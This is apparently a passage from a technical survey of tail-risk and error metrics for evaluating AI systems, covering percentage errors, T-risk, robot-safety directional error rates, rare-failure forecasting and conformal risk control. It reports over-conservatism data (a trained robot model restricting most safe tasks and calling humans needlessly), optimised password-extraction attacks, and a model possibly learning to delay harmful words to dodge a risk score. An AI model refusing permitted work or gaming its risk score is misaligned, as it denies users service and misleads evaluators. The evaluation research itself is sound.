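Outside forecasting, Torisan (2025), in *A Formalization of the Extended Collaborative Intelligence Index (X-CII)*, combines quality, efficiency and safety scores for teams of people and AI. The formula raises each score to the power 0.25, averages the results and raises the average to the fourth power. Because higher scores are better, this concave function penalises a weak component. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.49, compared with an ordinary mean of 0.63. Torisan then divides the result by the score of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. However, the safety component is based on an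 expected loss, which averages out rare disasters before the formula is applied. Torisan tested the index only on synthetic data, and the main scenario assumed a modest benefit from collaboration.

The closest match to a tail-sensitive index on a bell-curve scale comes from structural engineering. Engineers use a reliability index that expresses the chance of failure as a distance on a bell curve. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) adjusts this index for the severity of failures. A structure whose failures are milder than a bell curve would imply gets a higher index than its failure rate alone would give. The paper deliberately leaves the index undefined when failures are too severe for any bell curve to match. A symmetric index for AI systems could adopt the same rule, so a system with a tail like B's would get a warning instead of a number.

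## Treating errors in both directions alike

The indices described so far are based on losses, which have no direction. When an AI system predicts a quantity, such as a dose or a delivery time, its error also has a sign, and an evaluator has to decide whether a forecast that is too high counts the same as one that is too low. Evaluators face a similar choice with losses, because some summaries penalise unusually small losses as well as large ones.

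### Why percentage error favours low forecasts

Mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each error by the true value, drops the sign and averages the results. A forecast of 1,000 has an error of 100% if the true value is 500, but a forecast of 500 has an error of only 50% if the true value is 1,000. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than 100% unless it is negative, while a forecast that is too high can be off by any percentage.

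Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, explains that an organisation that uses MAPE to choose between prediction methods will systematically choose those that predict too low. Suppose that demand for a product is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40. A forecast of 20 has an expected percentage error of 50%, while a forecast of 10 has one of 42%. In this example, the best forecast under MAPE is 10, the lowest possible demand.

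Dividing by the forecast instead of the true value reverses the bias, and the best forecast becomes 40. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* illustrates both biases with analysts' forecasts of stock prices. When the forecasts were combined, methods that always gave lower results than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while methods that gave higher results ranked better on a second family of measures, called relative errors.

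Tofallis proposes a different starting point, the log accuracy ratio:

Log accuracy ratio = log(forecast / true value)

A forecast of twice the true value scores +0.693 and a forecast of half scores −0.693. Tofallis also proved that a regression model fitted by minimising the squares of these scores predicts the geometric mean. In the example, that is 20, which is more sensible than 10 but below the ordinary mean of 23.3. Treating ratios equally therefore doesn't make the total unbiased, and a shop that ordered 20 every week would fall about 14% short of total demand.

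### Turning the ratio into a score

A log ratio of 0.693 means little to most readers, so forecasters have looked for symmetric scores that read as percentages. The symmetric percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value:

sMAPE = 100 × mean of |forecast − true value| / ((forecast + true value)/2)

Forecasts of double and half the true value now both score 66.7%, which is symmetric but hard to interpret. The score also cannot exceed 200% if the forecast and the true value are both positive or zero. A forecast that is 100 times too high scores 196%, and one that is 1,000 times too high scores 199.6%. When the true value is zero, every forecast above zero scores 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000.

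Morley, Brito and Welling (2018), in *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio*, wanted a score for predictions of electron flux in the Earth's radiation belts, which varies by several orders of magnitude. Their median symmetric accuracy takes the median size of the log ratios and converts it to a percentage:

Median symmetric accuracy = 100 × (exp(median of |log(forecast / true value)|) − 1)

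A score of 100% means that half of the forecasts are within a factor of two of the true value. Morley and colleagues tested their score on simulated data with errors of exactly a factor of two. The score was 100% whether the forecasts were all too low, all too high or a random mix, while MAPE was 50%, 100% and 74.3% respectively.

The score is undefined if the forecast or the true value is zero. It also requires the logarithm of the ratio. Morley and colleagues found several radiation belt studies that mistakenly calculated a percentage error on logged data instead. If the true value is 100,000 and the forecast is 170,000, the error is 70%, but the percentage error between their base-10 logarithms is only 4.6%.

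*A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* (Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios, 2025) uses a bounded function to avoid division by zero. The paper points out that relative errors neglect the peaks of a signal. In its artificial example, one forecaster is noisy everywhere and the other captures every peak exactly but is flat in between. Squared error gives the better score to the forecaster that captures the peaks, while MAPE gives it to the noisy one. The proposed score measures each error relative to the distance from the bottom of the signal's range and again relative to the distance from the top. "Symmetric" here means that the score treats the two ends of the range equally, not that it treats doubling and halving equally.

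The user has to set that range, and the choice can greatly affect the results. When Vanegas Arias and colleagues used the score to fit a standard model to weekly sales, the mean absolute error on later weeks was about 179,000 with the bounds set at each series' extremes, but 232 with the range widened by a tenth at each end. The score is also a poor measure of disastrous errors, since no single error can add more than π to the total before averaging.

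### Bringing the tail back

Morley and colleagues chose the median to make the score resist outliers. When they added much wider noise to a tenth of their simulated forecasts, the median symmetric accuracy rose only from 22.71% to 22.79%. The outliers were probably fewer or milder than they describe. Noise eight times as wide on a tenth of the points should have raised the score to about 26% and MAPE to around 200%, but they report a MAPE of 24.71%. Even a rise to 26% would be very small when a tenth of the forecasts are badly wrong.

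They give bad data and the late prediction of a large change as examples of what a robust score should not penalise heavily. Bad data is a good reason to limit the influence of outliers. But a system that predicts a large change too late has made a real error, which may be the most important one in a safety evaluation.

Suppose System F misses by a factor of 1.2 on all of its 1,000 forecasts. System G misses by a factor of 1.1 on 990 forecasts, by 3 on eight and by 100 on two. For each size of miss, half of the forecasts are too high and half are too low. In the last three rows of the table, a miss is the forecast divided by the true value, or the true value divided by the forecast if the forecast is too low.

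| Summary | System F | System G |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 18.3% | 20.5% |
| sMAPE | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Median symmetric accuracy | 20% | 10% |
| 99.5% quantile of the absolute log ratio, as a factor | 1.2 | 3 |
| Expected shortfall, 99%, of the absolute log ratio, as a factor | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Expected shortfall, 99%, of the miss itself | 1.2 | 22.4 |

Both symmetric percentage scores make G look about twice as good as F. MAPE is sensitive to G's tail, but almost only to the forecast that is 100 times too high, which adds 9.9 percentage points. The forecast that is 100 times too low adds 0.1.

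A high quantile or the expected shortfall of the absolute log ratio keeps the symmetry and shows that G's worst misses are larger. The quantile stays at 3 however large the two worst misses are. Expected shortfall does depend on their size, but here too it is better to compute it from the misses themselves and take the logarithm last.

### The centre that a symmetric tail score implies

A tail score based on absolute errors also favours a particular correction to the forecasts. *The Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization, Statistical Estimation, and Machine Learning* (Grechuk, Malandii and colleagues, 2025) extends a framework that connects measures of risk, deviation, regret and error. In this framework, every measure of error has a matching central value, the constant that leaves the smallest error when subtracted from the data. For the mean absolute error, that constant is the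 median.

Expected shortfall of the absolute error has a central value too. At level α, it is the average of two symmetric quantiles:

Centre = (VaR((1 − α)/2) + VaR((1 + α)/2))/2

At α = 98%, these are the 1% and 99% quantiles. Suppose a forecaster's log ratios have a 1% quantile of −0.1 and a 99% quantile of 1.1, so its worst forecasts are much too high. The midpoint between them is 0.5, and dividing every forecast by e^0.5, or 1.65, minimises the symmetric tail score. But a typical forecast that was accurate before is then 39% too low. A developer who optimises a symmetric tail score may therefore make ordinary forecasts worse to balance the extreme ones.

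The framework also covers an error measure that ignores misses below a chosen size and counts only the excess above it. It suits tasks where small misses in either direction are harmless. If the threshold is a factor of 1.2, System F's mean excess on the log scale is 0 and G's is 0.016. Grechuk and colleagues show that the measure's central value is again an average of two symmetric quantiles, so it can favour the same kind of correction.

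### Penalising both tails of the loss

Holland applies the idea of two-sided penalties to the losses themselves. His threshold risk, or T-risk, has the formula

T-risk = η × θ + mean of ρ((loss − θ)/σ)

The function ρ turns a distance from the threshold θ into a penalty. Holland takes it from a family with a shape parameter, written here as s:

ρ(x) = (|s − 2|/s) × ((1 + x²/|s − 2|)^(s/2) − 1)

The penalty is x²/2 at s = 2 and log(1 + x²/2) at s = 0. As s falls towards minus infinity, the penalty approaches 1 − exp(−x²/2), which is bounded.

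| Parameter | What it controls |
|---|---|
| θ, the threshold | The loss from which the measure counts deviations; a user can fix it or choose the value that minimises the T-risk |
| η, the weight | How much the threshold itself adds to the score; it can be negative |
| σ, the scale | How far a loss must be from the threshold to count as distant |
| s, the shape | How fast the penalty grows for distant losses |

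When θ is the same for every system, η adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change the ranking. If the user minimises over θ, with s = 2, η = 1 and σ = 1, the T-risk equals the mean plus half the variance, apart from a constant of one half. That gives 5 for System A and 162.5 for System B.

With θ and σ fixed at 1 and the term η × θ left out, the quadratic and bounded penalties rank A and B in opposite orders. The order changes between s = 1, where A scores 1.18 and B scores 1.39, and s = 0, where they score 0.74 and 0.47. Changing the scale σ can also reverse the order. With the bounded penalty and σ at 100, B's score is five times A's, because a loss of 10 is now close to the threshold while a loss of 400 is still far from it. Someone who reports a T-risk therefore has to justify several settings, any of which might change the ranking.

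#### Flipping the tail

Holland simulated losses from a lognormal distribution, shifted so that its mean was zero, and then reversed the sign of every loss. The three one-sided measures (expected shortfall, the entropic measure and the highest mean loss among nearby distributions) dropped sharply, but T-risk did not.

System B shows that expected shortfall can change when the sign of every value is reversed. Subtracting the system's mean of 1 leaves 990 values of −1, eight of 24 and two of 399, and expected shortfall at 99% is 99. After the signs are reversed, the ten largest values are all 1, so expected shortfall is 1. The average of half the squared distance from zero is 162 before and after the reversal.

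Holland wants this property for training. Training losses can have long tails in either direction, particularly when they have no lower limit, as when the loss is a negative reward. Some common losses have no minimum on the training data, so an algorithm can keep lowering them indefinitely. Because heavy tails affect the stability of training, he considers being unable to control both tails a real limitation. He proves that a learning algorithm based on T-risk converges under heavy-tailed losses without a manual cap on the size of its updates, and in his experiments it was robust to noisy, unbalanced labels.

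This reason does not carry over to scoring a finished system, where an unusually small loss is good. Suppose one system causes a loss of 10 in every case, and another causes a loss of 10 in half of the cases and no loss in the rest. The mean plus half the variance is 10 for the first system and 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 for the second. The second system gets a much worse score, although its loss is never larger than the first's and is smaller in half of the cases.

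Setting the threshold at zero solves the problem by making the measure one-sided. No loss lies below zero, so reducing a loss can never raise the T-risk. An evaluator can still use s and σ to control how much large losses count.

An unusually low loss may mean that a system saw the answers in training or that a grader missed errors, but an evaluator should investigate those cases instead of adding a penalty to the score. A two-sided measure is more useful for comparing groups of users. Grechuk and colleagues cite 2019 work by Williamson and Menon that defines fairness as the deviation among the risks of subgroups. Even so, this deviation can rise just because one group does better, so evaluators should report it with each group's loss.

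### When one direction is worse

Symmetry in the forecasts is harder to dismiss, since a dose can be too high or too low, but errors of equal ratio rarely do equal harm. Suppose that for a certain drug, doubling the dose causes a loss of 100 and halving it causes a loss of 5. One system doubles the dose in its ten worst cases out of 1,000, and another halves it. Their absolute log ratios are identical, so any summary of those ratios gives both systems the same score. Yet the expected shortfall of their losses at 99% is 100 for the first system and 5 for the second. For a different drug, the underdose might be the dangerous error.

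Asymmetric costs also change what a system should do when it is uncertain. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that a request is an attack. Blocking has the lower expected cost when that probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad, it should block above 1%.

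The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text, on six datasets for content moderation, safety and document filtering. For one model, the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies ranged from 0.034 on one dataset to 0.29 on another.

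Messoudi and Mansar treat a missed harmful input as a critical failure and a false alarm as a loss of usefulness. They set a limit on the false omission rate, the share of harmful inputs among those that the filter allows, then let through as many inputs as possible within that limit. To choose the cutoff, they test a fixed sequence of candidates on separate data and stop when the evidence that a candidate meets the limit is too weak. This procedure exceeded the limit in 7.8% of the settings where they could measure the rate, compared with roughly half for simpler methods.

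A limit on the false omission rate can be far too lenient when harmful requests are rare. Harmful cases made up between 44% and 67% of the moderation and safety test sets. If only 1% of real requests are harmful, a filter that allows everything has a false omission rate of 1%, well within the 5% limit that was the strictest Messoudi and Mansar tried. An evaluator also needs to know the share of harmful requests that get through, which in this case would be 100%.

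### Reporting each direction separately

Instead of choosing how to weight the two directions, an evaluator can publish an error rate for each. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, do this for models that control robots. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, all taken from generated videos. The model has to decide whether to proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or proceed under constraints. In the sequences, it can also try to recover from a failure or call a human. Cui and colleagues define three directional error rates:

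- Harmful acceptance is the share of tasks the model should refuse on which it simply proceeds.
- Under-conservatism is the share of tasks that require refusal, clarification, constraints or human help on which it simply proceeds.
- Over-conservatism is the share of safe tasks on which it does anything other than proceed.

The table shows some results for the sequences. Complete accuracy requires the right type of response, a correct account of any risk and a workable next action. EmbodiSafety-4B is a version of Qwen3.5-4B that Cui and colleagues trained on safety examples.

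| Model | Complete accuracy | Harmful acceptance | Under-conservatism | Over-conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 9.6% | 83.5% | 88.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 27.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

The extra training more than doubled complete accuracy and eliminated both kinds of dangerous error, but the model then restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks. A symmetric score would barely reflect this change, since the plain average of under- and over-conservatism rises only from 35.3% to 36.0%. If a missed intervention counts ten times as much as a needless restriction, the weighted average falls from 25.4% to 6.5%.

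With separate rates, readers can apply their own weights. GPT-6 Astra does better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the plain average, but if hazardous and safe tasks are equally common, Claude does better when a missed intervention is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a needless restriction. If only 1% of a robot's tasks are hazardous, a missed intervention would have to be more than about 430 times as bad for Claude to do better. The comparison is also imprecise. The published percentages imply that only 57 of the sequences were safe tasks, and the difference in over-conservatism between the two models amounts to nine of those tasks.

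An error rate in one direction means little without the rate in the other. RoboBrain2.0-7B almost never restricts a safe task, but only because it almost always proceeds. For this reason, Cui and colleagues do not highlight the lowest over-conservatism in their results.

The definitions also miss some errors. Agreeing to a prohibited task under constraints, for example, counts as neither harmful acceptance nor under-conservatism. Cui and colleagues report confusion between recovery and human help separately. Training also made EmbodiSafety-4B call a human more often in cases it could have handled itself, from 7.1% of them to 55.6%.

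Directional rates also count a spilled drink and a serious injury equally. To account for severity, an evaluator can assign each error a loss and report the expected shortfall separately for missed interventions and needless restrictions. For a system that recommends doses, the evaluator would report one figure for the worst overdoses and another for the worst underdoses.

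## Estimating the tail from a limited test

The scores given so far for Systems A and B describe one finished test. A developer deciding whether to deploy B cares about its future losses, but has only a sample of 1,000 test cases from which to estimate them. Suppose B's true rates match its test results, so each new case has a 0.2% chance of a loss of 400 and a 0.8% chance of a loss of 25. Another test of 1,000 cases could still give very different scores.

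### Ten cases out of a thousand

Expected shortfall at 99% on 1,000 cases is the average of the ten largest losses, and two of them account for 80% of B's figure. The table shows how B's scores would change if a fresh test had a different number of losses of 400 but still had eight losses of 25.

| Losses of 400 | Probability | Mean loss | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 0.2 | 20 |
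| 1 | 27.1% | 0.6 | 60 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 1.4 | 137.5 |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 1.8 or more | 175 or more |

The probability of none is 0.998 to the power 1,000, or 13.5%. B's measured mean loss is then a fifth of its true value, and the tail score falls by the same proportion. When no more than 1% of cases have any loss, the worst 1% contains every loss, so expected shortfall at 99% is exactly 100 times the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if failures are rarer than the tail level, expected shortfall is a fixed multiple of the mean.

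The ranking of A and B by expected shortfall varies less from test to test than the estimates themselves. Even in a test with no losses of 400, B's expected shortfall is about 20, still worse than A's 10. It would fall below 10 only if the test also had three or fewer losses of 25, which happens about 0.6% of the time. The two systems have the same true mean, but B's mean would look better than A's in slightly more than half of fresh tests.

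B's moderate errors provide this protection, but not every system has them. System E causes a loss of 1,000 in one of every 1,000 cases and no loss in the rest. A fresh test of E contains no losses 37% of the time, and E then gets a perfect score on every measure.

Precision improves slowly as the test grows. The standard error of B's mean is 18 divided by the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to 10% of the true mean takes 32,400 cases. A's mean reaches the same precision with 900.

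### Failures that never appear

Even a test with no failures of a certain kind gives an upper bound on their rate. A system with failure rate p passes all n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n cases without a failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three".

After 1,000 cases without a failure, the limit is 0.3%, which is higher than B's actual rate of disasters. If each failure caused a loss of 400, a rate of 0.3% would add 1.2 to the mean loss, more than B's entire mean. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts per hazard category, so a chatbot with no violations in a category could still have a true rate of up to 0.3% on prompts of that kind. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million cases takes about three million cases without one.

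The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future use. If an evaluator makes 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 originals, the test may provide little more information than 50 prompts would, and 50 cases without a failure only put the failure rate below about 6%. The rule bounds only how often a failure happens, so an evaluator still has to decide separately how bad it would be.

### When bootstrap intervals mislead

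Evaluators often measure the uncertainty of a score with a bootstrap. They draw 1,000 cases from the test at random, allowing repeats, calculate the score for the new set, and do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

A bootstrap can only reuse losses that occurred in the test. Suppose a fresh test of B has eight losses of 25 and none of 400. The bootstrap interval for expected shortfall then runs from about 7.5 to 25, while the true value is 100. Because 13.5% of tests contain no loss of 400, the 95% interval includes the true value at most 86.5% of the time.

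The method works better when the tail contains dozens of cases and no single case dominates. It works poorly for the largest possible loss, for quantiles close to the edge of the data, and for losses so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. Resampling related cases as though they were independent also makes the intervals too narrow, so reworded versions of one prompt should stay together in each draw.

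### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Extreme value methods use the shape of the observed tail to estimate losses larger than any observed. They rely on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a threshold u and record the share of cases above it, ζ.
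2. Subtract u from each loss above it to get the excesses.
3. Fit the generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale β and a shape ξ, and the probability that an excess is greater than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ). When ξ is 0, this becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/β).
4. Calculate the tail measures from the fitted curve:

VaR(α) = u + (β/ξ) × (((1 − α)/ζ)^(−ξ) − 1)

ES(α) = (VaR(α) + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ), if ξ is less than 1

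The shape ξ determines how quickly large losses become rare. The losses have an upper limit if ξ is negative, and their tail is heavier than exponential if ξ is positive. At ξ = 1 or above, expected shortfall is infinite, so the average over the worst cases does not converge as the test grows.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 losses exceed a threshold of 20 and the fitted scale is 10. The results then depend on the shape as follows.

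| Shape ξ | VaR, 99% | ES, 99% | VaR, 99.9% | ES, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 46 | 59 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 89 | 141 | 283 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 482 | 385 | 3,766 |
| 1 | 60 | Infinite | 510 | Infinite |

Value at risk at 99% changes little because it lies inside the observed data, but expected shortfall at the same level includes losses far beyond the data and so changes greatly.

Fifty excesses give only a rough estimate of the shape. The standard error of the usual estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.21 if ξ is 0.5, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. If the scale stays at 10, the expected shortfall at 99% ranges from 50 to 480 over that interval. Reporting only the central figure of 89 would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

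A higher threshold leaves fewer excesses to fit, but a lower one may include ordinary errors that provide little information about extreme ones. Evaluators therefore usually repeat the fit at several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimated shape parameter is stable.

This method needs losses on a continuous scale, such as money or forecast errors, and enough of them to fit a curve. A and B are unsuitable because all of A's errors have the same loss, and B has only ten errors, with two distinct loss values. Even with many errors, a curve can extrapolate badly, as ERRORQUAKE's did when Wang used it to predict severe errors on harder questions.

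### From a small test to deployment

A chatbot's harmful responses may be too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore extrapolates from a continuous score for how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, such as the probability p that the model's response to it is harmful. A prompt with p = 0.001 will probably produce a harmless answer in a test, but it still indicates more risk than one with p = 0.000001.

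*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes the method in detail. The evaluator converts each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and keeps the ten highest. In a test of M prompts, the evaluator assigns the highest score a rarity of 1 in M + 1, the next a rarity of 2 in M + 1, and so on. The evaluator then fits a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of these rarities, and extends it to predict the scores of rarer prompts.

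For example, suppose the line passes through a score of −3 for one prompt in 100 and −2 for one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity then raises the score by 1.

| Rarity of prompt | Score | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3 | 0.0000002% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful response, but the line predicts that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include a prompt with about a 37% chance of producing one. If the line continues beyond the test data, this prediction is much more informative than the rule of three.

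#### Why the forecasts can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error of such a forecast into three main parts. One is noise from the small sample of high scores. With ten scores and the usual rarities, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, because the top score in a test is on average rarer than the rarity assigned to it, which makes the line too steep.

Another part comes from curvature. The straight line predicts too much risk if high scores become rare faster than an exponential curve implies, and too little if they become rare more slowly.

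The remaining part appears when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. The line then describes only the common kinds, so the forecast is too low. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret and 0.32% of prompts are specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts contains no such attack about 87% of the time, but a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one about 94% of the time. No method can estimate how the model responds to the attacks from ordinary prompts alone.

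They also tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. That forecast covered only about eight times as many prompts as the test, while a real deployment may be thousands of times larger than its test.

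These results cover one collection of prompts and one mild kind of failure, so other such forecasts may not be too low. The results still show that a low forecast is weak evidence of safety unless the test includes the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures.

#### Changing the model to fit the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password example, this training reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training or for correcting the forecast afterwards.

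A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks most changes that would raise a risk score. A gentler version for the WildChat prompts reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 while barely changing the model.

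Only someone who can retrain the model can use this approach, and it needs a deployment-sized set of scores for training. Training on a risk score can also make that score less trustworthy, since a model might learn to put the harmful words later in its response. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in longer responses from the 4-billion-parameter model and found no leaks among 8,064 samples after training, compared with 388 before. An outside evaluator would still want to test the new model with measures its developer had not used.

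### Spending the test budget on the tail

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can test those cases more often. Suppose B causes losses of 400 only on questions about drug doses, which make up 5% of its use. These losses then occur on 4% of dose questions. If half of a 1,000-case test consists of dose questions, it should contain about 20 such losses instead of two.

The evaluator then has to correct for the extra dose questions by counting each one as 0.1 of a case (5% divided by 50%) and every other question as 1.9. Without these weights, B would look ten times as dangerous as it is. The extra dose questions reduce the standard error of the estimated disaster rate from about 71% of the rate to 22%, without increasing the total number of cases.

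This technique depends on knowing which cases are risky and how common they are. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures can be dangerous, for example if the system can act outside the test. Two methods from 2026 are designed to identify the risky cases during the test.

#### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP, which searches for prompts that cause increasingly severe behaviour and tracks how rare they are. The evaluator supplies a measure of severity, a threshold for failure and a small "surrogate" language model. RARETRAP estimates the probability of a failure and returns prompts that caused one. It needs only the target model's responses, not access to its internal workings.

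RARETRAP starts with lists of 200 random numbers. A fixed formula uses the surrogate's vocabulary to turn each list into a prompt of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). The search then proceeds as follows.

1. Generate 1,000 prompts and measure the severity of the target model's responses.
2. Keep the worst 100 and use the severity at that cutoff as the first threshold.
3. Make small changes to the numbers behind those prompts and accept a change only if the response stays above the threshold. This takes 900 new evaluations.
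4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the threshold for failure is within reach.

Each completed round multiplies the probability by 0.1. For Qwen3-14B, the failure was extremely repetitive text, and RARETRAP needed three rounds of conditioning. In the last set, 41% of responses were failures, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.41, or 0.041%. This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts from the same source would have produced about 1.5 failures on average.

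Eshra and colleagues measured the gain by comparing the severity of the responses, not the errors of the estimates. For one version of Nvidia's Nemotron model, the median response to a random prompt was 386 tokens. In successive RARETRAP sets, the medians were 375, 739 and 20,003 tokens, the last being the longest the test allowed. In four comparisons with direct random sampling, the average of five RARETRAP estimates fell within the 95% interval from the direct sample. The method has no such validation for much rarer events.

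They also applied it to two commercial models, counting a response of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure. They estimated that the probability of failure was about 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort.

These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts come from a formula. They can also change drastically with the surrogate. The estimated chance of an overlong response from the Nemotron model was 54.5% when it served as its own surrogate but 0.93% when a small Qwen model did. Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same surrogate, and even then the models may rank differently in deployment.

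RARETRAP also needs a severity measure that rises gradually. With System B's losses, 990 of the first 1,000 cases would tie at zero, so the cutoff for the worst 100 would also be zero. Every case would meet that cutoff, and the first round would not guide the search. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that ties can bias the estimate and leave the problem for future work.

#### Tail-Influence Sampling

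Some AI systems work in several steps, such as answering a question, checking the answer and revising it. If evaluators can restart the system at any step, they don't have to run the whole process every time. Bourigault and colleagues' method, Tail-Influence Sampling, determines which steps to sample more often to get the best estimate of expected shortfall.

The evaluator provides a fixed system, a list of its possible states and a sampling budget. A pilot uses part of the budget to sample every step equally. From the results, the evaluator builds a rough model of how the steps connect and calculates how strongly uncertainty at each step affects the final expected shortfall. The remaining samples go mostly to the steps with the largest effect, and the final estimate uses only these samples.

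If σ measures a step's effect and n is its number of samples, that step contributes about σ²/n to the variance of the estimate. The best allocation makes n proportional to σ. With 1,000 samples and two steps whose effects are 1 and 3, an equal split gives a variance of 0.020. Allocating 250 samples to the first step and 750 to the second reduces it to 0.016.

The gains were larger in a standard simulation called CliffWalking, in which an agent must cross a grid beside a cliff. With the same amount of sampling, Tail-Influence Sampling had a mean squared error 76% lower than sampling complete runs and 41% lower than sampling each step according to how often the agent reached it.

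Using a pilot to allocate samples can produce a larger error than splitting them equally. When Bourigault and colleagues constructed a problem in which every step mattered equally, their method had four to five times the error of an equal split. A small pilot can also miss a rare, serious outcome, and the method then gives too few samples to the step that causes it. In tests on workflows in which language models reviewed their own answers, the basic method was worse than an equal split for two of the six models.

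A safer version averages the allocation with one based on how often the system reaches each step. This reduced the error in both of those cases to less than a tenth of the equal split's. For one model, Phi-4-mini, the safer version's error was between 29% and 64% of that of complete runs in reviews of financial calculations with six model calls. These experiments sampled from stored response probabilities, so they don't measure savings in live use.

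On the financial tasks, an allocation designed for estimating the mean usually did even better than the safer version. This fits the earlier result that expected shortfall moves with the mean when the failure rate is below the share of cases in the tail. For a system like B, with errors in about 1% of cases and a tail level of 99%, designing the test around the tail instead of the mean would help little or not at all. The pilot can indicate whether the two allocations differ enough to matter.

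### Guarantees without a model of the tail

An evaluator can restrict a system so that its expected shortfall stays below a chosen limit, instead of estimating the system's tail. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* does this with an automatic harm score and a set of human ratings.

For each test prompt, the evaluator generates several responses and has people rate their harm. For any cutoff on the automatic score, the loss for that prompt is the worst human rating among the responses below the cutoff. A stricter cutoff never raises this loss. The evaluator calculates the expected shortfall of the loss at a series of cutoffs, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the most permissive cutoff that keeps the total within the limit. In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer.

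The guarantee holds even if the automatic score is inaccurate, though a poor score leads to a stricter cutoff, which rejects more responses. The guarantee also requires that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that losses have a known upper limit.

The size of the margin depends on how much the evaluator is willing to assume. One version uses a normal approximation, whose standard error for expected shortfall is

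SD of max(loss, VaR(α))/((1 − α) × √n)

This version is the least wasteful, but its guarantee holds only as the test becomes very large. Suppose a test of B contains eight losses of 25 and no losses of 400. The estimate is 20, and the formula gives a standard error of about 7, so the upper 95% limit is 32. B's true expected shortfall is 100. Since 13.5% of tests contain no loss of 400, the limit is too low in at least 13.5% of tests, rather than the intended 5%. B's losses violate the theorem's assumption of a continuous distribution, but so do the losses in many graded safety tests.

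Another version holds for tests of any size. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can be from the true one. For 95% confidence, it moves every quantile up by √(log(40)/(2n)). With 1,000 cases the shift is 4.3 percentage points, so the entire worst 1% lies beyond the observed data. The method replaces that 1% with the largest possible loss, so the limit gives no information about the system. At the 99% level, observed losses affect the limit only if the test has more than about 18,400 cases. A third version, based on Berk–Jones statistics, is less conservative in the tail but still more conservative than the normal approximation.

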